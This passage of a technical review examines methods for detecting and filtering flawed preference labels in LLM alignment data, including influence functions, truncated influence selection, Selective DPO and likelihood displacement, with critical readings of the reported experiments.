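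They also asked GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro to pick the more helpful answer in each pair. At the same rate of false alarms, influence scores caught 5.3 percentage points more of the flipped labels than GPT-4o for length and 14.8 points more for sycophancy. Both were strong models in 2024, but a current model might well do better.

An AUC of 0.80 is less impressive when the goal is to delete bad labels, because bad labels are rare. A cut-off that catches 80% of the length-flipped labels also flags 33.6% of the others. In a dataset of 15,000 labels, it would flag roughly 5,500, of which about 790, or one in seven, were flipped. For sycophancy, catching 80% of the flipped labels means flagging more than half of the dataset. The true precision is probably somewhat higher, since some of the unflipped labels were already wrong.

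To find out how many, Min and colleagues scored the original dataset, in which they had planted no bias. Four annotators, two of them authors, judged the 100 lowest-scoring pairs and 100 random pairs without seeing the original labels.

| Pairs inspected | Label wrong | Label correct | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length, 100 lowest scores | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| Length, 100 random | 13 | 69 | 18 |
| Sycophancy, 100 lowest scores | 55 | 36 | 9 |
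| Sycophancy, 100 random | 33 | 59 | 8 |

For length, wrong labels were more than three times as common among the lowest-scoring pairs as in the random sample, so the method worked well on data with natural errors. But dropping all 100 pairs would also remove 38 correct labels, which are probably not representative of correct labels in general. The shorter answer wins every pair in the Concise set, so a correct label that favours a longer answer is at particular risk of a low score. Sending the 100 pairs to a second rater seems much better, because the rater could fix the 47 wrong labels and keep the 38 correct ones.

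Min and colleagues also tried repairing the labels automatically by flipping the lowest-scoring ones and retraining. They report accuracy separately for the Concise set and for a Verbose set of the 3,492 held-out pairs in which the longer answer won. The last column below averages the two accuracies, weighted by set size.

| Training labels | Concise | Verbose | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| With planted length bias | 49.9% | 44.9% | 47.1% |
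| Lowest 3.28% flipped | 54.5% | 42.8% | 47.9% |
| Lowest 6.56% flipped | 59.4% | 40.8% | 48.8% |
| Lowest 9.84% flipped | 64.1% | 38.1% | 49.3% |
| Original labels, no planted bias | 58.5% | 41.8% | 49.0% |

When Min and colleagues flipped 9.84% of the labels, 1.5 times as many as they had corrupted, accuracy on the Concise set was more than five points higher than with the original data. They suggest that the extra flips fixed biased labels already in the original data. That may be part of the explanation, but accuracy on the Verbose set fell at every step, and combined accuracy barely changed. Combined accuracy was also no better than chance, even with the original labels, so this reward model is a poor test of whether the repair improved quality. The sycophancy results are more encouraging. With the most labels flipped, the reward model got 225 of 321 validation pairs right across both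 sets, compared with 218 with the original labels, though this is a small difference.

### What the validation set contributed

The method needs little validation data. Length bias detection stopped improving at about 50 validation pairs, and sycophancy detection at about 100. An expert could label that many in a day or two.

The choice of pairs matters far more than the number. When Min and colleagues replaced the Concise set with 145 pairs from HelpSteer2, a different preference dataset, in which the more helpful answer was also the shorter one, the AUC for length bias fell from 0.80 to 0.620. HelpSteer2 has prompts from real ChatGPT users and answers from a newer model, whereas Anthropic-HH consists mostly of simple questions with answers from an older model. Using all the held-out Anthropic-HH pairs, whether the longer or the shorter answer won, also gave worse detection than the Concise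 set, though it still worked to some degree.

With the Verbose set, the AUC was 0.202, about as far below chance (0.5) as 0.80 is above it. The scores still separated the flipped labels from the rest, but they ranked the flipped labels as the helpful ones. A developer who validated on those pairs would have kept the planted bias and discarded labels that opposed it. Influence scores found the biased raters because Min and colleagues already knew which bias they were looking for and had chosen validation pairs that opposed it.

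### Correcting the rater

A developer could also use the influence scores to change how a rater labels instead of deleting data. Min and colleagues simulated this with an expert, Alice, who has time to label only 432 pairs of answers, and a non-expert, Bob, who labels 8,218. Every answer comes with human scores from HelpSteer2 for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Each rater applies their own weights to the four scores and prefers the answer with the higher total. Alice gives correctness the most weight and slightly penalises verbosity. Bob has five alternative sets of weights, which all reward verbosity, and he initially agrees with Alice on about 73% of his pairs.

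The correction works as follows:

1. Train a reward model on Bob's labels.
2. Compute the influence of each of Bob's labels on the loss over Alice's pairs, and split his labels at the median into a helpful half and a harmful half.
3. For each pair, subtract the four scores of the answer Bob rejected from those of the answer he chose.
4. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two halves using these differences, and give its weights to Bob.

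Bob's agreement with Alice rose by 15.8 percentage points, while the reward model's accuracy on her pairs rose by only 2.2. Using activation distances instead of influence scores in the same procedure made Bob a worse rater. The median split treats half of Bob's labels as harmful, although only about 27% of them conflict with Alice's, so it must misclassify many labels. The classifier can tolerate these errors because it estimates only four weights from thousands of pairs. Noisy scores may therefore be more useful for finding a pattern in a rater's mistakes than for deciding which labels to delete.

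The simulation assumes that Alice and Bob see identical quality scores and differ only in how they weigh them. Real non-experts often don't notice that an answer is wrong, and changing their weights wouldn't fix that. Bob also applies his new weights perfectly, which a person couldn't do.

### Do the scores predict what retraining would do?

Finding planted errors doesn't show that the scores accurately estimate the leave-one-out value. Min and colleagues couldn't check this directly because exact influence required too much computation for their model. Earlier studies of smaller networks had already given reasons to doubt the accuracy of such scores.

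*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) compared influence estimates with actual retraining. In a tiny network, the rank correlation was 0.97 when training included weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and about 0.51 when it didn't. On images of handwritten digits, the correlation for the test image with the highest loss was 0.87 in a small network and 0.22 in a 50-layer one. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, correlations were below 0.15. Retraining was also an unreliable benchmark on ImageNet, because training the full model for two more passes through the data changed the loss on one test image by 0.679, which could easily hide the effect of removing a single photograph.

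Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, offered an explanation. They broke the gap between influence estimates and retraining into five parts. Three of these exist because influence functions answer a different question:

- Retraining starts from the original random parameters, whereas an influence function describes small changes around the finished model.
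- To make the Hessian invertible, researchers add a constant to its diagonal, which has the same effect as penalising movement away from the finished parameters.
- Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, so a retrained model also changes simply because it has trained for longer.

The other two parts are true approximation errors, one from treating a curved response as a straight line and one from solving the equations inexactly. Bae and colleagues found these to be much smaller. They therefore defined the quantity that influence functions do approximate, the proximal Bregman response function. It is the parameter setting θ that minimises

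(1/n) · Σ D(θ, θ₀; j) − ε · ℓ(i; θ) + (λ/2) · ‖θ − θ₀‖².

θ₀ is the finished model, and D measures how far the predictions on training example j have moved from those of θ₀. The middle term favors a higher loss ℓ on example i, with a small weight ε. The last term keeps the parameters close to where they were. Across five networks trained on digits, influence estimates had a rank correlation of between −0.08 and 0.12 with retraining from scratch, and between 0.52 and 0.99 with this new quantity.

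Influence functions are still partly useful for auditing raters. To find suspicious labels, a developer can reasonably ask how the current model's validation loss would change if the model partly unlearned one label and otherwise stayed the same. Bae and colleagues show that the answer can help find mislabelled examples. But a developer who wants to delete a tenth of the data and train a new model needs to know the effect of retraining, and Bae and colleagues found that the error from the linear approximation grew sharply as they removed more examples.

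### Tests on language models

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that DataInf, the approximation Min and colleagues used for their scores, did badly in some tests. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on a mixture of harmful and harmless examples, then looked for the training example with the most influence on a harmful answer. With 20 examples of each kind, DataInf picked a harmful one 92.5% of the time. With 20 harmful and 230 harmless examples, its rate fell to 7.3%, while a simple comparison of the model's internal representations picked a harmful one 97.7% of the time.

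Length-flipped labels were about as rare in Min and colleagues' data as harmful examples were in Li and colleagues' data, but influence functions still outperformed activation-based scores. The task may explain the difference. Harmful requests resemble one another, so similarity is a strong clue. It is probably a weaker clue for flipped preference pairs, because flipping a pair's label leaves its two answers unchanged. Min and colleagues also combined many validation pairs, whereas Li and colleagues scored one harmful answer at a time.

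Li and colleagues argue that influence functions are more fundamentally flawed because changes in parameters don't correspond to changes in behaviour. Harmful and harmless fine-tuning moved Llama's parameters by the same distance, but only the harmful data broke its safety training. The comparison measured only the size of the parameter change, which weakens the argument because influence functions also account for its direction.

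*Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (Fein and Aranguiz-Dias, 2025) is the closest test of actual deletion. They trained a small reward model on about 8,500 pairs of short summaries and used influence functions to score the pairs against 100 validation pairs. Dropping the worst 10% improved test accuracy by 1.5%, which wasn't statistically significant. Scores computed without the Hessian were about as good as random selection at finding harmful pairs, much as Koh and Liang's digit experiment would suggest. But these simpler scores were better at finding helpful pairs, and removing the top 30% by those scores reduced the reward model's accuracy to chance.

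More recent results are mixed. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) reports finding over 90% of mislabelled digits with under 1% false positives, but separating mislabelled chest X-rays from correctly labelled ones much less well. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained small language models with and without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern or fact, so they knew which sentences had taught it. For the model trained on the most text, the share of the ten highest-scoring sentences that contained the target was as high as 86% for one pattern, but at most 30% for reflexive pronouns and 35% for facts. With less training text, the share for reflexive pronouns was considerably higher. Many of the high-scoring sentences that lacked the target were indirectly relevant, as when "the boy hurt his knee" supports "the boy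 hurt himself". K-FAC, a more faithful approximation of the Hessian, gave the most consistent scores, and using no Hessian gave the weakest.

The largest improvement in accuracy comes from abandoning the Hessian formula. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) treat the whole training run as one long calculation and apply the chain rule backwards through every step, which gives the exact derivative of the final loss with respect to each example's weight. They tested this by removing random 1% subsets of the data used to fine-tune Gemma-2B, a small language model. Earlier methods did no better than guessing, but MAGIC's predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the actual losses, so accurate estimates are possible in large networks.

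The result holds for one training run with a fixed starting point and data order. The training procedure must also respond smoothly to small changes in the weights, and it often has to be modified to do so. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) instead aims to predict how a change in the data shifts the whole range of models that different random seeds would produce. Checking such predictions takes many training runs. For *LoRIF* (2026), a method for scaling up influence estimates, it took 2,550 runs to measure the effect of removing just 50 examples from a small model's training data.

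Ilyas and Engstrom's random 1% subsets are also an easier case than a developer's deletions. The labels in the lowest-scoring tenth of a preference dataset mostly push the model in the same direction, so their combined effect can be far from the sum of their separate scores, as with the 20 similar pairs in the earlier worked example.

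## Preference pairs that help one model and harm another

An influence score measures how a preference pair affects one particular model, so the same pair can have different scores for different models. Zhang and colleagues claim that a pair that benefits one model may harm another, and that the best pairs for a given model have middling influence rather than the highest. They argue against treating quality as a property of the pair itself, as developers often do when they filter preference data, for instance by keeping the pairs whose two answers get very different scores from GPT-4 or an outside reward model.

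### Training on each third of the data

Zhang and colleagues drew 5,000 training pairs, 3,000 validation pairs and 300 test pairs at random from UltraFeedback, and used two small models, Qwen3-0.6B-Base and Llama-3.2-1B. After supervised fine-tuning, each model went through five passes of DPO on the 5,000 pairs. After each pass, they estimated every training pair's influence on the validation loss, leaving out the Hessian, and split the pairs into equal thirds. They then resumed training from that point, using one third at a time, and tracked the DPO loss and the average implicit reward margin on the test pairs.

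| Third used for further training | Test loss | Average test margin |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest influence | Rises | Falls below zero |
| Middle | Falls steadily | Rises |
| Highest influence | Falls, then rises | Keeps rising |

The pattern was similar for both models, and it persisted when they used overlapping groups that each held 60% of the pairs.

The average margin and average loss can rise together, as they did for the highest third, even though a larger margin on any one pair always means a lower loss on that pair. Suppose ten test pairs each have a margin of 0.5, which gives an average loss of 0.474. If training pushes two of the margins up to 8 and the other eight down to −0.5, the average margin rises to 1.2, but the average loss also rises, to 0.779. The two large margins can't offset the higher losses on the other eight pairs, because a pair's loss can't go below zero.

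Zhang and colleagues conclude that the highest-scoring pairs overfit the validation set. They argue that preferences are subjective, so the validation gradient is an imperfect guide to what people want, and the pairs that match it most closely are suspect. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The test pairs came from the same dataset as the validation pairs, and GPT-4 labelled both, so a consistent bias in the validation labels would also appear in the test labels and wouldn't raise the test loss. The model could still have overfitted the 3,000 particular validation pairs. The clearest sign of this would be the validation loss continuing to fall while the test loss rose, but Zhang and colleagues plotted only the test loss.

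Another possibility is that the scores were right about the direction but training went too far. An influence score predicts the effect of a very small step. The highest-scoring pairs all push the model in a similar direction, and training on them alone could move it well past the point where that direction was useful. The initial fall in test loss fits this explanation. So does the result from Fein and Aranguiz-Dias, whose reward model dropped to chance accuracy when they removed the top 30% of pairs by a similar score. High-scoring pairs seem to carry information that a model needs, even if it shouldn't train only on them.

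### The truncated influence function

Their proposed rule, the truncated influence function (TIF), keeps only the middle of the ranking:

TIF(i) = 1 if δ_low < influence(i) < δ_high, and 0 otherwise.

The two thresholds are percentiles of the influence scores, and the developer trains on the pairs for which TIF equals 1.

Zhang and colleagues also give a formal argument for selecting the middle third, but it doesn't show that the middle is better. If a share η of the validation labels is wrong, each observed score is the score that clean labels would give plus an error that grows with η. They are right that the observed top scorers are then less reliably the true top scorers. But if the clean scores and the errors are independent and normally distributed, pairs with higher observed scores still have higher clean scores on average, so random labelling errors would shrink the advantage of the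 top third without reversing it.

The middle third might also be safe because it includes pairs that hardly change the model. DPO's training steps shrink as the margin grows, so well-learned pairs have almost no influence and fall in the middle third. Zhang and colleagues count these pairs as high-quality, but stable results from them are partly to be expected.

### Two substitutes that need less compute

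Computing exact scores for 5,000 pairs took about ten hours on one high-end GPU with Llama-3.2-1B, even without the Hessian. So Zhang and colleagues looked for substitutes that only require running the model on each pair.

The first measure, the loss difference, is the current model's loss on a training pair minus the loss of an auxiliary model trained on the validation set. A large positive difference means that learning the validation set also made the pair's label more likely. If the auxiliary model were one small gradient step away from the current one, the difference would be proportional to the Hessian-free influence score. In practice the auxiliary model trains for much longer, so this holds only approximately. On Qwen3-0.6B-Base, the correlation between loss difference and influence was 0.77.

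The second substitute is the implicit reward margin itself, which needs no validation set. Its correlation with influence was 0.67 on Llama-3.2-1B.

The combined method has four steps:

1. Train the model briefly on all of the training pairs, and train the auxiliary model on the validation pairs.
2. Compute both scores for every training pair.
3. Keep the pairs that fall in the middle range on both scores, typically the middle 80% of each.
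4. Train the model on those pairs for longer.

Scoring the 5,000 pairs took about five minutes. The combined selection also matched the one based on exact influence better than either substitute did alone. The overlap coefficient is the number of pairs in both selections divided by the size of the smaller selection. After the first pass of DPO, it was 0.77 for Llama-3.2-1B and 0.78 for Qwen3-0.6B-Base. This agreement is weaker than it looks, because two random selections that each keep 60% of the data would have an average overlap of 0.60.

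The main experiments used 48,908 training pairs and 12,227 validation pairs from UltraFeedback. The five models were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B-Base and three sizes of Pythia, an older family of open models. Each was trained separately with DPO and with SLiC, a related method that stops widening the margin on a pair once it is large enough. LLM judges then compared each trained model's answers with those of the supervised fine-tuned model it started from.

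Zhang and colleagues report that training on a selected 50% to 64% of the data raised win rates by an average of 13.58% relative to training on all of it, or about nine percentage points. With DPO, for example, Llama-3.1-8B's win rate on UltraFeedback prompts rose from 77.6% to 84.0%. Training on a random 64% of the pairs gave 74.8%, so using less data doesn't explain the gain. The extra validation pairs don't explain it either, since adding them to the ordinary training data produced no clear improvement. Pythia-410M was the only model they also trained on pairs selected by exact influence, and the results were similar to those from their own selection method.

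The method even worked when they flipped 40% of the validation labels at random. Llama-3.1-8B's win rate was still 79.0%, slightly better than with all the data. Random flips are a mild test, though. Flipping a label reverses that pair's gradient, so flipping 40% of them at random shrinks the average gradient to about a fifth of its length but leaves its direction roughly unchanged. A bias shared by many of the labels wouldn't cancel out like this, as Min and colleagues' experiment with the Verbose set showed.

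### Do models disagree about the same pairs?

Some difference between models' scores is inevitable. What matters in practice is whether models disagree enough that each needs its own data.

Zhang and colleagues compared the pairs that their method selected for each of the five models. They report in their discussion, without giving a number, that selections for two Pythia models overlapped more than selections for models from different families. This suggests that some of the disagreement between models is real, since estimation error alone should not depend on model family. But they compared only the selected sets, and sets this large overlap heavily by chance. A rank correlation over all the pairs would have been more informative.

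They also don't report how well two runs of the same model agree. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues found that common influence estimates aren't robust to randomness in training. In one comparison, changing only the order in which the model processed the data moved an estimate from 8.65 to 3.42. Wang and Jia found that rankings based on leave-one-out and Shapley values barely correlated between random seeds. If Llama's and Qwen's rankings differ about as much as two Llama rankings from different seeds, the disagreement is weak evidence that the models differ.

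The most direct test would be to train Llama on the pairs selected for Qwen, and Qwen on the pairs selected for Llama. Zhang and colleagues didn't do this, so they never observed a selection that helped one model and harmed another because of which model's scores were used to make it.

The closest evidence comes from one of the paper's baselines, which kept the 64% of pairs with the largest gaps in GPT-4's scores. This filter doesn't depend on the model being trained, so both 8B models should have received the same pairs. When the models were trained with DPO and tested on Vicuna-Bench, a set of 80 questions, the filter raised Llama-3.1-8B's win rate from 73.8% to 80.3% and lowered Qwen3-8B-Base's from 62.1% to 52.2%. With only 80 questions, differences of this size could partly be due to chance. On the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval, the filter raised Llama's win rate by 2.7 points and left Qwen's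 unchanged.

It seems fairly likely that the same data can help one model more than another. Gao and colleagues similarly report that a model's capacity limits how difficult its training pairs can be. The same reward model can also teach one policy better than another. The stronger claim, that an individual pair helps one model and harms another, is still mostly an inference from the scores.

### Why influence favours what the model finds easy

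Zhang and colleagues present the correlation between influence and the implicit reward margin as a convenience, since the margin takes much less computation. A high margin means that the model already favours the response labelled as better, which is how Gao and colleagues identified easy pairs. A positive correlation therefore also means that influence tends to be higher for easy pairs.

A rough calculation shows why the correlation is so strong early in training. For a given pair, let a be the direction in which the parameters must move to make the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Let s be the distance and direction the parameters have moved since DPO began, and let q be the average direction that the validation pairs call for. For small movements,

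m ≈ β · (s · a), and influence = β(1 − σ(m)) · (q · a).

At first, s is roughly proportional to the average direction of the training pairs. When the training and validation pairs come from the same dataset, s and q point in similar directions. The factor 1 − σ(m) is also close to ½ for every pair, so margin and influence are nearly proportional. Both measure how well the pair agrees with the dataset's general tendency, without using any information about whether the label is right.

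As training continues, the margins grow and the factor 1 − σ(m) shrinks the influence of the best-learned pairs, so the relationship should weaken. By the fifth pass on Llama-3.2-1B, the correlation had fallen to 0.06. But the selection method computes its scores after a short warm-up, when the relationship is still strong.

Related work measures ease more explicitly. In *DavIR*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues score examples by how much fine-tuning reduces the model's loss on them. They call this reduction "learnability" and show that it is closely related to DPO's implicit reward.

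The combined method drops the pairs with the highest margins as well as those with the lowest, so it does not simply keep the easiest pairs. The margin also contributed little by itself for the two 8B models. Selecting by margin alone gave Llama-3.1-8B a win rate of 76.9% on UltraFeedback prompts, slightly below the result with all the data, while selecting by loss difference alone gave 82.4%. *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, by Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues, points out that studies disagree about whether easy pairs are better training data.

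The pairs at the bottom are the main concern for oversight. They include the ones where the model has moved furthest against the label, and the margin can't distinguish a wrong label from a correction the model still needs.

Some methods therefore add an outside estimate of quality. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for LLM Alignment?*, measure the gap between the model's current margin and a target margin from an explicit reward. A pair that the model hasn't learned can still score well if the explicit reward strongly supports its label. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, this method did worse than theirs on Llama-3.1-8B and about equally well on Qwen3-8B-Base. *Data-DPO* (2026) combines a score for the target model with an external quality score and a measure of diversity. The outside estimate can also be wrong, but its errors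 won't necessarily fall on the pairs that are difficult for the model.

### Were the low-scoring labels wrong?

Zhang and colleagues describe the lowest third as having "a high likelihood of being noisy or ambiguous". Their evidence is that training on those pairs raised the test loss and made the average margin negative. Nobody judged the labels independently. In their version of UltraFeedback, the chosen answer is the one GPT-4 scored highest, and the rejected answer was picked at random from the other three. LLM judges decided the win rates, and no human assessed a label at any stage.

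Correct labels can produce exactly the same training results as incorrect ones. The earlier one-parameter reward model, trained on 100 correct pairs, gave the longer answer a 0.70 probability of being better. If training continues on only the 30 pairs in which the shorter answer is better, that probability falls. By the time it reaches 0.30, the loss on those 30 pairs has dropped from 1.204 to 0.357, but on the correct validation set the loss has risen from 0.611 to 0.950 and the average margin has fallen from 0.34 to −0.34. Training on an unrepresentative part of the data is enough to cause all three changes, even though every label is correct.

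The claim that low-scoring pairs are noisy also fits poorly with the paper's main thesis. Whether a label is correct doesn't depend on the model, so if low influence mostly reflected wrong labels, largely the same pairs should score low for different models, apart from estimation error. The more the scores differ between models beyond that error, the less wrong labels can explain the low scores.

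Another experiment suggests that the discarded data still had some value. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B-Base on only the pairs that their method had dropped. The models did clearly worse than with all the data but still beat their supervised fine-tuned versions in 11 of 12 comparisons. That would be surprising if most of the labels were wrong. But the dropped pairs came from both ends of the rankings, so the low-scoring pairs could have been much worse than the average suggests.

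Many of these pairs may be ambiguous rather than mislabeled. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that most disagreements between human annotators came from factors such as underspecified tasks and response style rather than noise. A label that reflects a minority view about style could easily have low influence without being a mistake.

UltraFeedback still needs a blind audit of its labels like the one Min and colleagues ran on Anthropic-HH, which found that more than a third of the lowest-scoring labels were correct. A few hundred pairs would be enough for a useful first comparison, especially if some had scored low for one model and others for all five.

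## Dropping preference pairs that are hard to learn

Gao and colleagues recommend dropping the preference pairs that are hardest for a model to learn. They argue that most of these pairs aren't mislabelled, but that some correct labels are beyond a model's capacity and training on them makes its answers worse. A developer who followed this advice would knowingly remove correct feedback, probably mostly on tasks where the model is weak.

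### How stable is difficulty?

Their two measures of difficulty are the learned step and the DPO loss on held-out pairs, which they call validation loss. Both reflect how well the rest of the dataset predicts a pair's label. A label can be hard to predict because it is wrong, but also because it reflects an unusual taste or depends on a skill the model lacks.

Gao and colleagues measured the order in which models learned 300 preference pairs from UltraFeedback. They trained four models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, ten times each, using different subsets of the data and different random seeds. The order was consistent across runs. For each model, the average learned step had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.93 with average validation loss, so validation loss is a good substitute that takes less compute.

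This looks much better than the leave-one-out and Shapley rankings that Wang and Jia compared, which barely correlated between seeds. But a score can be consistent across runs and still be misleading. If most of a dataset favours long answers, a correct label that favours a short one will be hard to predict in every run.

The same pairs also tend to be hard for models of different sizes, which is some evidence against the view that each model needs its own data. However, a 7B model did slightly worse with a 3B model's ranking of the pairs than with its own.

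### Selective DPO

The method that Gao and colleagues built on these scores works as follows:

1. Split the dataset randomly into halves and train one model on each half with DPO. Repeat with two more random splits, which gives six models.
2. Compute each pair's DPO loss with the three models that didn't train on it, and average the results.
3. Rank the pairs by average loss and keep the easiest share, which was 50% for UltraFeedback.
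4. Train the original model on these pairs with DPO, from easiest to hardest.

The ordering in the last step seems to matter little, since shuffling the easy pairs gave similar results.

The abstract reports a "9–16% higher win rate" on AlpacaEval 2, measured in percentage points of the raw win rate. In relative terms, the raw win rate rose by 63% for Llama-3-8B and more than doubled for Mistral-7B. The gains are smaller after correcting for length.

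| Measure | Mistral-7B, DPO | Mistral-7B, Selective DPO | Llama-3-8B, DPO | Llama-3-8B, Selective DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, raw win rate | 12.5% | 28.9% | 15.5% | 25.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | 15.1% | 27.1% | 18.2% | 24.9% |
| GSM8K, school maths problems | 30.4% | 14.5% | 54.8% | 48.8% |

Gao and colleagues took the AlpacaEval figures for ordinary DPO from another paper, but they also ran their own comparisons on four models and two datasets. In every comparison, training on the easy pairs beat training on all the pairs.

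To test the role of model capacity, they trained Qwen-2.5 models of three sizes on Argilla-dpo-mix-7k, a small, reputedly high-quality dataset. They sorted the pairs from easy to hard, measured the win rate at different shares of the data, and fitted a parabola to the results. The best share was 64% for the 3B model, 71% for the 7B model and 81% for the 14B model.

This is good evidence that some hard pairs, though not necessarily all, are useful to a more capable model. The best share of pairs to keep should approach 100% as models grow if capacity is the only problem, but level off earlier if some of the labels are also wrong. We can't tell which from three models of up to 14B parameters. Today's leading models are far more capable than these three, so a cut-off tuned on a 7B model from 2024 probably discards too many pairs for them.

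### Are the hard labels wrong?

Gao and colleagues tested this by flipping the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs in the Argilla dataset. Mistral-7B's performance still dropped when training reached those pairs, so they concluded that label noise was not the primary cause.

The test is weaker than it seems, because flipping reduces errors only if more than half of the flipped labels are wrong. The hardest 40% is about 2,800 pairs. If 80% of the labels were wrong among the hardest 700 and 10% among the other 2,100, there would be 770 errors. Flipping all 2,800 labels would raise that number to 2,030, but flipping only the hardest 700 would lower it to 350. So the result is consistent with mostly correct labels, with pairs that have no clear winner, and with a substantial minority of errors concentrated among the hardest pairs.

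Training on hard pairs reduced performance more with UltraFeedback, which earlier work had found to contain mislabelled examples, than with the cleaner Argilla set. Gao and colleagues note this difference, which suggests that labelling errors contribute to the drop. When they flipped the UltraFeedback labels that conflicted with a reward model, ArmoRM, the raw win rate rose by only 0.4 to 0.6 points, but this corrects only the errors that ArmoRM can detect.

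Flipping can also fail on pairs that really are bad. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compares 13 ways of cleaning preference data. One method scores each pair with six reward models and flags it as unreliable if more than half score the rejected answer higher. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, removing the flagged pairs raised the average score of the trained model's answers from 6.32 to 8.48, while flipping them lowered it to 3.18. Yeh and Li also read 50 flagged pairs from another dataset. Many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions without any product data, and a model would learn little from either order of the answers. Some of the other flagged pairs were labeled correctly to begin with.

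Gao and colleagues also read a few pairs at three levels of difficulty. The three pairs at the 60% mark, roughly where performance begins to decline, all had correct labels. Their tasks were adding two large numbers, making a logical inference, and translating from Japanese into Filipino. Two of the three hardest pairs looked mislabelled. In one of these, the user wanted punctuation added to a phrase, and the answer labelled as better went on to praise the scenery of the Inside Passage.

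In the easiest pairs, the rejected answer was written in a babyish voice full of giggles, while in one of the hardest, the chosen answer was similarly gushing. The model had presumably learned from the easy pairs to avoid this style, so a label in its favour was hard to predict.

Nine pairs are far too few to estimate an error rate, but they suggest that a single cut-off combines two groups a developer should treat differently: likely errors at the very end, and correct but difficult examples just before it.

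### Can the judges assess what the hard pairs teach?

ArmoRM measured the win rates in the flipping and model-size experiments, and GPT-4 Turbo judged AlpacaEval 2. Both compared answers to mostly general instructions, where better arithmetic or Filipino would rarely make a difference, and neither had to judge the dropped pairs. According to these judges, dropping hard pairs therefore improves ordinary chat answers, but the evaluation could easily miss the loss of a specialised skill.

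GSM8K avoids this problem because each question has a numerical answer. All four models tested scored lower on GSM8K with Selective DPO than with ordinary DPO, by 0.8 to 15.9 points. Gao and colleagues attribute Mistral's large drop to two causes: the hard pairs that the method removes often include maths questions, and the model often gave the right answer in a conversational style that broke the required format. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% brought Mistral's score back to 28.6%, so removing a fairly small group of pairs caused much of the loss.

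Language models are also less reliable when two answers are close. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, had GPT-4 compare the answers in each of 512 Anthropic-HH pairs 12 times. They sorted the pairs by how far apart a reward model scored the two answers. Among the fifth of pairs with the largest differences, GPT-4 gave the same verdict all 12 times on more than half and agreed with the human label 83% of the time. Among the fifth with the smallest differences, it gave the same verdict every time on fewer than 40% and agreed with the human label less than half of the time. The labels may be wrong, or GPT-4 may be unable to tell which answer is better. Newer judges might do better, but how often a judge agrees with the labels can't show which explanation is right.

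### Likelihood displacement

Hard pairs might also do harm because of how DPO works, even if the labels are right and the model is capable enough. DPO rewards a wider gap between the chosen and rejected answers, and the gap can widen while both become less likely. Suppose the chosen answer's probability falls from 0.50 to 0.10 and the rejected answer's from 0.40 to 0.01. The margin is then β · log 8, so the loss has fallen, but the total probability of all other answers has risen from 0.10 to 0.89.

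Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. It is harmless if the probability goes to answers with the same meaning as the chosen one, but it often goes to answers with a different meaning. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely.

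A language model chooses its next word by comparing its internal state with a vector for each word in its vocabulary. DPO moves that state in the direction of the chosen word's vector minus the rejected word's. Because "No" and "Never" share much of their meaning, the subtraction removes most of that meaning, and the remaining direction may favour an unrelated or opposite word.

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues measure the similarity between the two answers with the CHES score:

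CHES = h⁺ · h⁻ − ‖h⁺‖²,

where h⁺ and h⁻ are the sums of the model's internal states over the chosen and rejected answers. Pairs with high scores contributed most to displacement. This offers a different reason to drop some correct pairs, and it depends on the training method, so another method might be able to use them.

### Using the hard pairs instead

*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a method, MixDPO. It defines difficulty by the gap between the ratings that a language model gave the two answers when the dataset was built. MixDPO first trains with DPO on the pairs whose gap is at least 0.5, then with SFT on the chosen answers from the remaining 7,387 UltraFeedback pairs. SFT directly raises the probability of those answers and so avoids displacement.

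With Llama-3-8B, MixDPO achieved a length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 14.4%, compared with 9.4% for DPO. Pang and colleagues also compared three options after DPO training on the easy pairs. Continuing with SFT on the hard pairs gave a notably higher length-corrected win rate than stopping there or continuing with DPO.

It is less clear that the hard pairs themselves were responsible. Pang and colleagues say that the SFT stage counteracts overly long answers, and SFT on the chosen answers from easy pairs might have done the same. The result is also sensitive to the threshold. Raising it from 0.5 to 1 cut the length-corrected win rate to 6.5%, and raising it to 1.5 cut it to 3.8%, well below ordinary DPO. With Llama-3-8B, MixDPO did worse than DPO on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark.

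Their tests of Selective DPO are less favourable than the original results. On Llama-3-8B, it raised the raw win rate from 16.8% to 30.4% but lowered the length-corrected rate from 9.4% to 8.9%, so longer answers may explain the entire gain. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that Selective DPO favours longer responses. The method also lowered the corrected rate for Mistral-7B and raised it slightly for Qwen-2.5-7B. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the corrected rate fell from 19.5% to 3.3%, which looks more like a failed training run than a fair test. Although the testers developed a competing method and used a newer judge, their results make the original gains look less certain.

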